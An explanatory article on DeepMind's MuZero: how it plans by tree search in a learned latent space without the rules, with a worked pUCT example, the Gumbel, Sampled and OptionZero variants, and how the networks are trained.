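# MuZero: planning in a learned latent space without the rules, and its limits under partial observability

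## Planning, tree search and hidden information: the background

MuZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses its actions by looking ahead in a learned model of its environment, without being given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). It matched the strength of DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), although AlphaZero was given the rules of those games. It also set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games. Planning without the rules is easiest to understand after planning with them, so this section starts with the usual way of writing down a decision problem.

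### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, which is in some state at each step. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. The agent tries to maximize its total reward. In chess, the state is the position, an action is a legal move, and the reward is zero until the game ends, when it is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. In an Atari game, the rewards are the points scored at each step.

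The Markov decision process, or MDP, makes this exact. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a), which gives the expected immediate reward. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Whether this condition holds depends on what the state includes. In chess, it fails if the state is only the current diagram, because a position is a draw the third time it occurs and the diagram doesn't show earlier positions. It holds if the state also includes those positions.

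A policy, π, is a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole run, and the usual choice is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step, so the expected length of a run is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. MuZero's discount on Atari, 0.997, corresponds to roughly 330 steps. In the board games, where only the final result counts, γ is 1.

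The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from then on. It obeys a recursive equation:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′), summed over all s′

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next. If there are few states and T and R are known, a computer can find the best policy by setting every value to zero, replacing each one with the result of the best single step of lookahead, and repeating until the values stop changing. Chess has far too many positions for this method, but a program can start from the current position and search outward.

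### Tree search and AlphaZero

Looking ahead from a position produces a tree whose nodes are states and whose branches are actions. For half a century, game programs searched such trees with minimax. They looked ahead as far as possible, tried every move, scored the positions at the edge with an evaluation function, and assumed that each side picks what is best for itself. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026), who grew up as a researcher with minimax, recalls the shock of Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. It worked much better than minimax in Go, even though it sampled moves and deliberately skipped others, any of which might have led to a deep attack.

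Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one node at a time. Each pass, or simulation, starts at the root (the present state) and follows branches according to a rule that weighs how well a branch has done so far against how seldom the search has tried it. When the pass reaches a state that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node there and estimates how good that state is. Early programs made this estimate by playing the game to its end with largely random moves. The pass then carries the estimate back to the root, updating the visit count and average value of every branch on the way. Promising branches attract more visits, so the program can play the move it has visited most.

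AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), replaced random playouts with a neural network. The network takes a board position and outputs a value v, the expected result of the game, and a probability for each move; these probabilities are the policy prior. Each simulation tends to select moves with a high prior, a high average value and a low visit count. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move. It then rescaled the visit counts at the root to sum to 1 and sampled its move from the resulting search policy.

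It learned entirely from games against itself. After each game, training adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result, p the policy prior and π, in this formula, the search policy. The first term pulls the value towards the result, the second pulls the prior towards what the search preferred, and the third keeps the parameters small. Because 800 simulations usually find better moves than the network proposes unaided, the prior has a stronger player to imitate, and the next search starts from a better prior.

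In 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues suggest that part of the reason is that AlphaZero averages its network's evaluations over many positions, which tends to cancel errors, whereas minimax passes the largest error up to the root. This difference matters for any search that uses learned components.

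AlphaZero had no human games and no opening book, but it did have perfect knowledge of the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues identify three places where the search relied on it:

1. State transitions. Given a position and a move, a simulator computed the next position, so that every node in the tree held a position that could really arise.
2. Legal moves. At every node the simulator supplied the moves available there, and AlphaZero set the prior of all the others to zero. For chess the network's output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, nearly all of them illegal in any given position.
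3. The end of the game. When a simulation reached checkmate or a draw, the search stopped there and used the true result in place of the network's estimate.

The rules also shaped the format of the network's inputs and outputs, for instance through a marker for the right to castle. But everything depends on the first item in the list, because the program cannot build a search tree without a way to compute the next state.

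### When nobody supplies the rules

A robot arm has no such simulator. Friction, wear and the weight of an unfamiliar object all affect what a movement does, and a trial on the real machine takes time and may break something. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes real-world interaction in robotics and driving as often costly, slow or unsafe. A market is even harder to simulate, because the next price depends on what other traders decide, and they follow no published rules. A video game's program contains exact rules, but a player with only a screen and a joystick cannot read them, or try a move and then undo it.

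An agent without a simulator can learn one from experience, most obviously by predicting what it will see next. On Atari this means predicting the screen. At the resolution MuZero uses, one colour frame is 96 × 96 × 3 = 27,648 numbers. At each node the search needs only a reward, a value and a probability for each of up to 18 actions, at most 20 numbers in total. A model trained to reproduce frames therefore uses most of its capacity on details, such as moving backgrounds, that don't affect the choice of action, and it has to produce a frame for every node. Errors can also compound, since each predicted frame is the input for the next. In 2019 Schrittwieser and colleagues judged planning at the level of pixels computationally intractable for large problems, and on Atari the methods that learned a model of the screen did perform worse than those that learned to act without a model. Observation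 prediction is still used, mostly as a training signal. In the designs that Oh surveys in 2026, a decoder may still reconstruct the observation, but the lookahead uses compact vectors.

Two forerunners of MuZero already planned without predicting observations. *The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that updates an internal vector step by step and outputs a reward and a value at each step. It is trained only to make the accumulated total match the real return. The model had no actions, so it could evaluate but not choose, although it was used to pick opening shots in simulated pool, where it pocketed 27 balls in 50 attempts against 10 for an ordinary network of equal depth. *Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) added actions and a short lookahead. Its agent had to collect objects in a maze within a time limit. When the maze was predictable,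 it scored 9.29, against 9.30 for a rival that predicted observations. When the objects moved at random, it scored 8.11, while the rival scored 7.55, no better than always heading for the nearest object. It also beat a standard agent without lookahead on seven of nine Atari games. MuZero kept this approach and added a learned policy prior and a full tree search.

### Random outcomes and unseen facts

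The moving objects in that maze are an example of chance, which is easily confused with ignorance because an agent expresses both as probabilities. A future die roll is random, but a face-down card already has a fixed value that the agent cannot see.

Suppose an agent has to call a coin ten times and learns after each call whether it was right. If the coin is tossed afresh each time, the agent can expect five correct calls whatever it does. If the coin lies untouched under a cup, the agent has to guess on the first call, but the feedback reveals which side is up, so it can expect nine and a half correct calls. The first call has a probability of one half of being right in both games, but observing the hidden coin removes the uncertainty for all later calls, whereas a future toss can't be observed before it happens. An agent that treats the hidden coin as a fresh toss each time will therefore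 see no value in looking under the cup.

An MDP allows for chance, since T gives probabilities, but it assumes that the agent knows the present state. Many problems involve both chance and uncertainty about the state. The office robot in Kaelbling and colleagues' example sometimes overshoots when it turns, and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The 2019 version of MuZero addressed neither difficulty directly. Its learned transitions were deterministic, and Schrittwieser and colleagues set aside games like poker, in which players hold hidden cards.

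The partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP, extends the MDP to cover unseen facts. It keeps S, A, T and R and adds a set of observations with a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. The agent never receives the state. It has only its history, the observations and actions so far. From the history it can compute a belief b, a probability for every state the environment might be in, and it can keep the belief up to date by Bayes' rule:

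b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b), summed over all s

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely, and the denominator rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a tiger behind one of two doors, each equally likely at the start. The agent can listen, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum returns the old belief. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, the left door gets 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the right door 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075, and dividing by their total gives 0.85 and 0.15. If a second reading agrees, the products are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the belief in the left door rises to about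 0.97. If the second reading disagrees, the belief returns to exactly 0.5.

The best guess after either one or two readings is that the tiger is on the left, but the agent should act differently in the two cases. The safe door gives a reward of 10 and the tiger a penalty of 100, so opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −6.5 after one reading and about +6.7 after two. The agent therefore has to keep the whole probability distribution over states, called the belief. It needs nothing else from the history, because once the belief is known, the rest of the history gives no further information about the present state.

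The agent computes its belief, so it always knows the belief exactly, even though it never knows the state. It cannot know the next observation in advance, so it cannot be sure how the belief will change. From 0.85, listening again leads to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. The belief therefore evolves as a fully observed but stochastic process, an ordinary MDP whose states are probability distributions. An agent that plans over beliefs can treat unseen facts as random outcomes, and a plan that is optimal for this MDP is optimal for the original problem.

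The belief is a single number when there are two doors, but an enormous table when there are many possible states. *Reinforcement Learning* calls the exact computation of the belief and the best policy "wildly intractable". Updating the belief also requires T and O, which amount to the rules. An agent in MuZero's position has neither, so it has to rely on its history. On Atari, MuZero feeds the last 32 frames and actions to a network that compresses them into a vector, the latent state (Schrittwieser and colleagues call it the hidden state), and searches from there. Nothing in the design requires that vector to match the true state of the environment or to encode a belief about it.

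## How the search runs on three learned networks

In place of AlphaZero's simulator and single network, MuZero has three functions, all of them neural networks. The representation function, h, turns the history into the latent state at the root of the search. The dynamics function, g, takes a latent state and an action and returns a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function, f, reads a policy prior and a value off a latent state. In symbols:

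s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The subscript t counts real steps, and the superscript k counts imagined steps from the root. Once h has produced s⁰, the search receives no further observations, and g computes every later state in the tree. Training adjusts the weights of all three networks together using recorded play, and the weights stay fixed during a search.

In the 2019 system of Schrittwieser and colleagues, h and g are deep convolutional networks of 16 residual blocks each, and f is much smaller. The latent state is a stack of 256 planes. In board games each plane has the size of the board, and on Atari it is 6 × 6, so an Atari latent state has 9,216 numbers. The program feeds an action to g as extra planes of the same size. For a stone placed in Go, this is a plane of zeros with a single 1 at that point.

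### One decision, from root to action

The program builds a new tree for every decision. It calls h on the history to get s⁰, then f on s⁰ to get the root's value and policy prior. Each branch represents an action a in a latent state s and stores a visit count N, an average return Q, a prior P, a predicted reward and the latent state that follows.

A simulation begins at the root. At each node it takes the action with the highest score under a rule known as pUCT:

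score(s, a) = Q̄(s, a) + P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)) · [c₁ + log((Σ N(s, b) + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Both sums run over all actions b, and Q̄ is the average return after a rescaling described below. The rest of the formula is an exploration term. It is large for actions with a high prior, grows with visits to the node, and shrinks with visits to the action itself. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19652. The logarithm is about 0.003 after 50 visits and 0.04 after 800, so the bracket stays close to 1.25 at MuZero's usual simulation counts. The logarithm reaches 0.7 only after about 20,000 visits.

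As written, the formula gives every action a score of zero before any visit, because the sum under the square root is zero and so is every Q. The pseudocode that accompanies the paper, which the GitHub user ipsec has reposted as *MuZero pseudocode*, breaks the tie by using the visit count of the node itself. That count includes one visit for the node's creation. The root also starts with one visit, because the program backs it up once before the first simulation. The square root is therefore 1 at the first choice, and the search picks the action with the highest prior.

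The simulation continues down the stored latent states until it takes a branch with no stored state. The program then calls g once to get the reward and the new latent state, and f once to get that state's prior and value. It adds the new node to the tree with zero visits on every branch. A decision with 50 simulations therefore requires one call of h, 50 of g and 51 of f.

The program then carries the result back to the root. If the new node lies l steps from the root, the branch that leaves the state at step k receives the return

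G = rᵏ⁺¹ + γrᵏ⁺² + … + γˡ⁻ᵏ⁻¹rˡ + γˡ⁻ᵏvˡ

and the program updates the branch's average to (N · Q + G) / (N + 1) and its count to N + 1. Anyone implementing this from the 2019 paper should know that its printed sum starts one reward later, and so leaves out the reward on the very branch it updates. The pseudocode makes up for this by adding that reward when it scores the branch.

AlphaZero's values lay in a fixed range, so one setting of the constants could balance value against exploration. Atari returns can be tiny in one game and enormous in another, and next to an average of several thousand an exploration term of about 1 would have no effect. MuZero therefore rescales every average by the smallest and largest that the search has met in the tree so far:

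Q̄ = (Q − min) / (max − min)

Normalizing the Q values this way requires no knowledge of the game's scoring. For board games, the pseudocode fixes the range at −1 to 1 from the start, which reproduces AlphaZero's behaviour. An unvisited branch gets Q̄ = 0, the same value as the worst outcome in the tree (in a board game, a certain loss).

In two-player games, a position that is good for one side is bad for the other. The pseudocode stores each node's value from the viewpoint of the player to move there, but its scoring line does not negate the child's value, and it leaves the function that reports whose turn it is as a stub. An implementer has to make sure that each player picks the branch that is best for that player.

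After the last simulation, the program draws its action with probability proportional to N(a)^(1/T), where N(a) is the visit count at the root and T is a temperature. At T = 1 the probabilities match the search policy, and a lower temperature shifts them towards the most visited action. On Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues used T = 1 for the first 500,000 training steps, 0.5 for the next 250,000 and 0.25 for the rest. In board games, the pseudocode uses T = 1 for the first 30 moves and then always plays the most visited move. To vary the games it learns from, the program also mixes noise into the prior at the root, weighting the noise 25% and the network's prior 75%.

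### A search by hand

In this example, a single agent has two actions, left and right, and γ = 0.9. At the root, f gives a value of 0.3 and priors of 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right. It gives left and right priors of 0.8 and 0.2 at the node reached by going left, and 0.6 and 0.4 at the node reached by going right. The bracketed factor in the pUCT formula is 1.25 throughout.

In simulation 1, the root has one visit, from its creation. The search picks left because its higher prior gives it a score of 0.6 × 1 × 1.25 = 0.75, compared with 0.4 × 1 × 1.25 = 0.5 for right. There, g predicts a reward of 0 and f predicts a value of 0.1, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

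In simulation 2, the root has two visits. The tree contains only one average, so there is no range yet and the program uses 0.09 unchanged. Left scores 0.09 + 0.6 × 1.414 / 2 × 1.25 = 0.620, and right, still unvisited, scores 0.4 × 1.414 × 1.25 = 0.707. The search therefore picks right, which leads to a reward of 0.2 and a value of 0.5, for a return of 0.65.

In simulation 3, the range of values runs from 0.09 to 0.65, so left's value rescales to 0 and right's to 1. Left scores 0.650 and right scores 1.433, so the search goes right. Neither action at the next node has been visited, and the simulation goes left because of the prior. This gives a reward of −0.2 and a value of 0. The return for the root's right branch is 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = 0.02, and its average falls to (0.65 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.335.

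By simulation 4, the penalty has widened the range to between −0.2 and 0.65. Left rescales to 0.29 / 0.85 = 0.341 and scores 0.341 + 0.75 = 1.091. Right rescales to 0.535 / 0.85 = 0.629 and scores 0.629 + 0.333 = 0.963, so the simulation goes left. The search has found nothing new about left, but the bad result elsewhere raised the rescaled value of left's 0.09. The simulation takes left again at the next node and gets a reward of 0 and a value of 0.1, so the return is 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081.

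In simulation 5, left scores 0.336 + 0.559 = 0.895 and right scores 0.629 + 0.373 = 1.002, so the search goes right. At the next node, the branch with the penalty scores 0 + 0.530 = 0.530 and the unvisited right branch scores 0.707, so the search goes right again. The predicted reward for this move is 0.5 and the predicted value of the new node is 0.5, which gives a return of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 1.055.

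| Simulation | Score, left | Score, right | Path | Return at root | Left: N, Q | Right: N, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 | left | 0.090 | 1, 0.090 | 0, none |
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.707 | right | 0.650 | 1, 0.090 | 1, 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 1.433 | right, left | 0.020 | 1, 0.090 | 2, 0.335 |
| 4 | 1.091 | 0.963 | left, left | 0.081 | 2, 0.0855 | 2, 0.335 |
| 5 | 0.895 | 1.002 | right, right | 1.055 | 2, 0.0855 | 3, 0.575 |

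Left has 2 visits and right has 3, so the search policy is 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right, the reverse of the prior. At a temperature of 0.5 the program would choose right with probability 9/13, or 0.69, and at 0.25 with probability 81/97, or 0.84. The root average, including the initial 0.3, is 2.196 / 6 = 0.366. Training uses both the search policy and the root average.

The example rescales the averages using their own minimum and maximum. The pseudocode instead takes the minimum and maximum of the average values at the nodes, which leave out the reward on the branch leading to each node. After the second simulation, that range would be 0.1 to 0.5, and the average of 0.65 for right would rescale to 1.375. The rescaled averages can therefore fall outside the interval from 0 to 1 in games with large immediate rewards.

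### What replaces the rules

AlphaZero uses the rules to compute the next state, list the legal moves, and detect the end of the game. MuZero's dynamics network, g, replaces the first of these uses. The replacements for the other two are less obvious.

The program still gets the legal moves in the real position from the environment, and it removes all other moves from the prior at the root. Code that DeepMind released for a later version, posted by Mononofu (2022) as *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*, does this by keeping only the legal actions and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. Below the root the program has no real position to check, so every node gets a branch for every conceivable action, which in chess means 4,672 branches. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, this does little harm because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never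 occur in its training games. The search can still try such a move, however, and g will then return a reward and a latent state as it would for any other.

The search also has no test for the end of the game, so it can continue past a checkmate and keep applying moves to latent states. To make this harmless, training treats terminal states as absorbing, meaning that no move changes them, and the network learns to predict the same value from then on. An implementer can represent the game's result in the reward or in the value. In the pseudocode, the reward on the final move carries the result, and the value afterwards is zero. The paper's board-game experiments don't use reward prediction, so the value has to keep reflecting the result after the game ends. A program that omitted reward prediction but also set the value after the final move to zero would score a checkmate as a draw.

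### What goes into h, and how many simulations

The search gets all its information about the current situation through h. For Go and shogi, the input to h is the last 8 board positions, as in AlphaZero. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues increased this to 100 positions so that the network could predict draws correctly. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side, or 100 positions, without a capture or a pawn move.

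On Atari, the 32-frame input includes the actions because pressing a button does not always change the picture, whereas a move in chess always shows on the board. Each frame takes three planes and each action takes one, so h receives 128 planes. An event from before the 32-frame window cannot influence the search if it left no trace on the screen.

MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games, as AlphaZero did, and 50 in Atari, where there are far fewer actions and good policies are simpler. When Schrittwieser and colleagues varied the budget of fully trained Atari networks, the average score rose up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off, and the networks played well even when they acted on the prior alone.

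Search uses most of the computing power in training. For each board game, 1,000 of Google's TPU chips generated games while 16 trained the networks. On Atari, with fewer simulations per move and a smaller g, 32 chips generated games and 8 trained the networks. Cutting the number of simulations is therefore the most direct way to reduce the computing power MuZero needs, but pUCT performs poorly with very few simulations.

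### Very small budgets: Gumbel MuZero

Search can make the policy worse when there are fewer simulations than actions. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions whose true values are 0, 0 and 1. The policy prior is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so an agent that samples from the prior earns 0.2 on average. With two simulations and no noise, pUCT visits the first two actions, finds a value of 0 for both, and picks one of them, so it earns 0. Training then pulls the prior towards this worse policy. Adding noise at the root makes the search sometimes try other actions, but it does not guarantee improvement.

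Gumbel MuZero changes how the search picks actions at the root. It draws a random number g(a) for every action from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the logarithm of the action's prior probability. The action with the highest sum is then exactly a random sample from the prior. The m actions with the highest sums are a sample of m different actions, drawn without replacement. The search visits these actions, estimates their values q(a), and chooses the one with the highest

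g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a))

where σ is an increasing function. The proof that this can't make things worse, provided the values are correct, is short. The sampled set always includes the action that the prior alone would have produced from the same random numbers. Another action can only overtake it with a higher σ(q), and therefore a higher value. So for every draw of the random numbers, the chosen action is at least as good as the one the agent would have taken without search. In the example, the third action is among two sampled actions with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2/0.7 = 0.486. Whenever it is there, a strong enough σ will choose it, which raises the agent's average from 0.2 to 0.486.

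One visit may give a poor estimate of an action's value, so with larger budgets the method allocates its simulations by Sequential Halving. With 200 simulations and 16 sampled actions, there are four phases of about 50 simulations each. The 16 actions get about three visits each, the better half gets about six more each, the best four about twelve more, and the last two about 25 more. This suits the root better than pUCT does, because only the quality of the final choice matters there, and an exploratory visit to a bad action does no harm beyond using up a simulation.

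The training target also changes. Visit counts are a crude guide to the search's results when there are few simulations, so Danihelka and colleagues compute a new policy from the values. They add σ(q(a)) to each action's log prior and convert the sums back to probabilities. For unvisited actions, q(a) is an estimate of the average value under the prior, so these actions are neither favored nor penalized. The function σ multiplies the rescaled value by a constant and by the sum of 50 and the highest visit count, so the prior has less influence as the search gets longer.

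In 9 × 9 Go, Danihelka and colleagues trained agents with between 2 and 200 simulations per move and tested them with 800. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer, whereas Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. On the Atari game Ms. Pacman, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned with 2. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found in 2019 that MuZero could learn Ms. Pacman with 6, so MuZero's threshold seems to lie just below the game's eight distinct actions. Training on 9 × 9 Go ran 11.3 times as fast with 16 simulations as with 200, and 24.3 times as fast with 4. On full-size Go with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero, but not dramatically better.

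In their Atari tests on Beam Rider, which they chose as an example of a partially observable game, the results got worse when they raised the constant in σ so far that the prior had almost no influence on the search. The guarantee of improvement assumes correct values. When the values are only approximate, the prior is a useful check on them because it reflects accumulated experience.

### Large and continuous action spaces: Sampled MuZero

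Gumbel MuZero reduces the number of actions the search visits, but the prediction network f still has to output a probability for every possible action. A robot's joints can take any angle, and even a coarse grid of angles gives an unmanageable number of actions. With three settings for each of 56 joints, there are about 5 × 10²⁶ combinations.

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduces Sampled MuZero, which searches over only a sample of the possible actions. Each time it adds a node, it draws K actions from a proposal distribution β, normally the policy that f predicts for that node, and creates branches only for those. For continuous control, f outputs a separate distribution for each dimension of the action, and sampling one number from each gives a complete action.

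The sample brings in a bias that the search has to correct. An action with a high prior is more likely to be in the sample in the first place, and if pUCT then used the same prior to steer the visits, it would count the prior twice. Sampled MuZero therefore replaces P(s, a) in the pUCT rule with a quantity proportional to

(β̂(a) / β(a)) · P(s, a)

where β̂(a) is the fraction of the K draws that landed on a. When β is the policy itself, the two probabilities cancel and only β̂ remains. If 20 draws fall 12 times on one action, 5 times on another and 3 times on a third, the search runs with priors of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15. If all the draws differ, which is the usual case with continuous actions, the prior is uniform and the policy has done its work through the sampling. The rest of the algorithm stays as it was, including the visit counts as training target. Hubert and colleagues prove that the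 result approaches that of a full search as K grows, and in their experiments the corrected prior was much more robust than the plain one.

The Sampled MuZero experiments included games where a search over every action is possible, to measure how much sampling weakens play. In full-size Go, which has 362 actions, agents trained with K = 15, 25, 50 and 100 sampled actions, and at 50 they were already close in strength to MuZero searching every action. In Ms. Pacman, 2 sampled actions out of 18 were too few, but 3 were nearly enough. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. On control tasks, Sampled MuZero learned to move a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions from camera images alone. In a harder set of tasks with 56 dimensions, it beat the previously reported results with less than a tenth of the experience.

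Sampled MuZero did less well on a benchmark that adds delays, noise and missing information to control tasks. Hubert and colleagues gave the network a recurrent memory for this benchmark and report that it significantly outperformed the baselines at all three levels of difficulty. Their scores support this at the easy and medium levels. At the hard level, Sampled MuZero led on two of the four tasks and was slightly behind on a third (348 against 352 with a four-legged robot), while no method learned anything on the humanoid. Its score on the walking task fell from 960 at the easy level to 449 at medium and 71 at hard.

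### Several actions in one step: OptionZero

Gumbel MuZero and Sampled MuZero make the search tree narrower, while the more recent *OptionZero* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes it deeper. Many stretches of a game, such as walking down an empty corridor, need no decision at each step, so OptionZero lets the search treat a sequence of actions, called an option, as a single branch.

Each node has at most one option, which keeps the number of branches small. The option is the longest action sequence whose combined probability under the policy stays above one half. If each next action has probability 0.8, three actions have a combined probability of 0.512 and four have 0.41, so the option is three actions long. An extra output of f predicts this sequence directly. The program also trains g to take a whole option as input and return the resulting latent state and the total discounted reward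 in one call.

Selection then has two stages. The search first applies pUCT to the single actions as usual. If the winner is the first action of the option, the search applies pUCT again to choose between that action and the whole sequence. When a simulation follows an option, the search also updates the counts of the single actions that the option skips over, so the statistics at each node remain comparable with MuZero's.

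On 26 Atari games with 50 simulations per decision, OptionZero averaged 1,054% of the human score with options of up to three actions and 1,026% with up to six, against 923% for the same program without options. The best result is about 14% above the baseline, with gains in 20 of the 26 games. About three quarters of the options the agent used repeated one action. In Bank Heist, the score fell from 1,098 without options to 950 with up to three actions and 907 with up to six, which Huang and colleagues attribute to g having to learn too many different transitions.

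They also measured the average search depth, which was 14.5 steps without options, 20.7 with options of up to three actions and 24.9 with options of up to six. Even 14.5 steps is almost three times the five steps for which Schrittwieser and colleagues unrolled g in training.

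## How the networks are trained from experience

The five-step unroll is the core of MuZero's training. In the 2019 system of Schrittwieser and colleagues, the processors that generated games saved the observation, action, reward, search policy and average value at the search root for every step in a replay buffer. The training processors sampled positions from it, adjusted the weights of h, g and f, and released a new copy of the networks for play every 1,000 training steps. The buffer held the latest million games of Go, chess or shogi. For Atari, it held the latest 125,000 sequences of 200 moves, or 25 million positions.

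### One training example

The program picks a position t from the buffer and applies h to the history up to that point. It then applies g five times, feeding in the five actions that the agent really took next, and applies f to all six latent states. The result is six policy priors, six values and five rewards. The recorded play provides a target for each, and the loss adds up the errors:

loss = Σ ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + Σ ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + Σ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

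Here π is the stored search policy, u the observed reward and z the value target. The first two sums run from k = 0 to K = 5. The third runs from 1 to 5 because h predicts no reward (the 2019 paper starts all three at 0). The policy error ℓᵖ is the cross-entropy −Σ π(a) log p(a), as in AlphaZero's loss. For board games, the value error is a squared error and there is no reward term. The gradient from every error flows back through the repeated applications of g into h, so one update trains all three networks.

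The targets contain information that the latent states lack. The search at t + 3 began with the real observation at that step, but the prior p³ is trained to match the search's result using only the history up to t and the next three actions. Training therefore favours latent states from which f can predict the result of a later search that had more information.

In board games the value target z is the final result, as in AlphaZero. Atari games can last half an hour, so there MuZero adds up the rewards of the next n = 10 steps and uses a stored root average, ν, for everything after them:

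zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

Suppose the agent scores 1 point on the third step after t and 4 points on the eighth, and the search ten steps after t gives an average value of 20 at its root. With γ = 0.997, the value target is 0.997² × 1 + 0.997⁷ × 4 + 0.997¹⁰ × 20 = 0.994 + 3.917 + 19.408 = 24.32. Most of this total comes from the networks' own estimate, which is useless at first. The estimate improves because each target also includes some real rewards, whose influence spreads back to earlier positions during training.

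### Keeping the training stable

The varying scale of Atari returns causes trouble in training too, because under a squared error a miss of 1,000 points produces a gradient a thousand times as large as a miss of 1. MuZero therefore compresses rewards and values before it compares them:

ψ(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1) + 0.001x

The 2019 paper prints the last term inside the bracket, which would give it the wrong sign for negative x. For the target above, ψ(24.32) = 4.056. The network outputs a probability for each whole number from −300 to 300, so the target becomes a weight of 0.944 on 4 and 0.056 on 5. Training can then use cross-entropy, which Schrittwieser and colleagues found more stable than squared error when the scale of the rewards varies. The 601 whole numbers cover returns from about −58,700 to 58,700. For the search, the program averages the whole numbers, weighted by the network's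 probabilities, and inverts ψ, so the values in the tree are in ordinary points.

The compression biases value estimates when returns vary by chance. If a position leads to a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability, its value is 50. But the average of ψ(0) = 0 and ψ(100) = 9.15 is 4.57, which converts back to about 30.

The gradient from an error at the fifth step passes back through all five applications of g, so a long unroll could produce gradients that outweigh the others. To limit this, MuZero also divides each loss by K and halves the gradient each time it passes from one application of g back to the one before. The halving gives the errors from the five steps weights of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and 1/16 at the first application. These add up to about 1.94, and the sum would stay below 2 for an unroll of any length.

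The other technique rescales every latent state so that its smallest value is 0 and its largest is 1, the same range as the action planes that enter g with it. Without this bound, a g that enlarged its input by 10% at each step would make the values more than a hundred times as large over 50 steps.

On Atari, MuZero also chooses its training positions by prioritised replay. It picks each position with probability proportional to |ν − z|, the gap between the root average and the value target, so it trains more often on positions where the two differ most. To avoid distorting the result, it multiplies each position's loss by 1/(N · P), where N is the number of positions and P is the position's probability of being picked. For two positions with gaps of 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 and the multipliers are 0.67 and 2, so each loss has an average weight of 0.5, as it would under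 uniform sampling.

### What the loss leaves untrained

Training unrolls the dynamics function g only along recorded actions. If the agent has always pressed left in some position, g is never trained on the result of pressing right there, so its output for that action is extrapolated from other positions where the agent did press right. The search routinely uses such outputs because it tries actions the agent never took, and they also affect the next policy target through the visit counts.

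While the agent keeps playing, its overestimates of actions tend to be corrected, because it takes those actions and the real rewards go into the replay buffer. Underestimates are corrected this way only if the noise added at the root of the search leads the agent to try the underrated action.

The loss also has no term that compares a latent state with an observation. In an unroll from t, the networks do not receive the observations at t + 1 to t + 5, which affect the unroll's loss only through the searches that produced the targets. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026), which studies this kind of training in linear systems, calls it implicit learning of the latent dynamics. The aim is value equivalence, which means that the model yields the right values whatever its latent states contain.

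### The results of 2019

Training took a million steps, with 2,048 positions per step in board games and 1,024 in Atari. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although it used less computation per search node (16 residual blocks against AlphaZero's 20).

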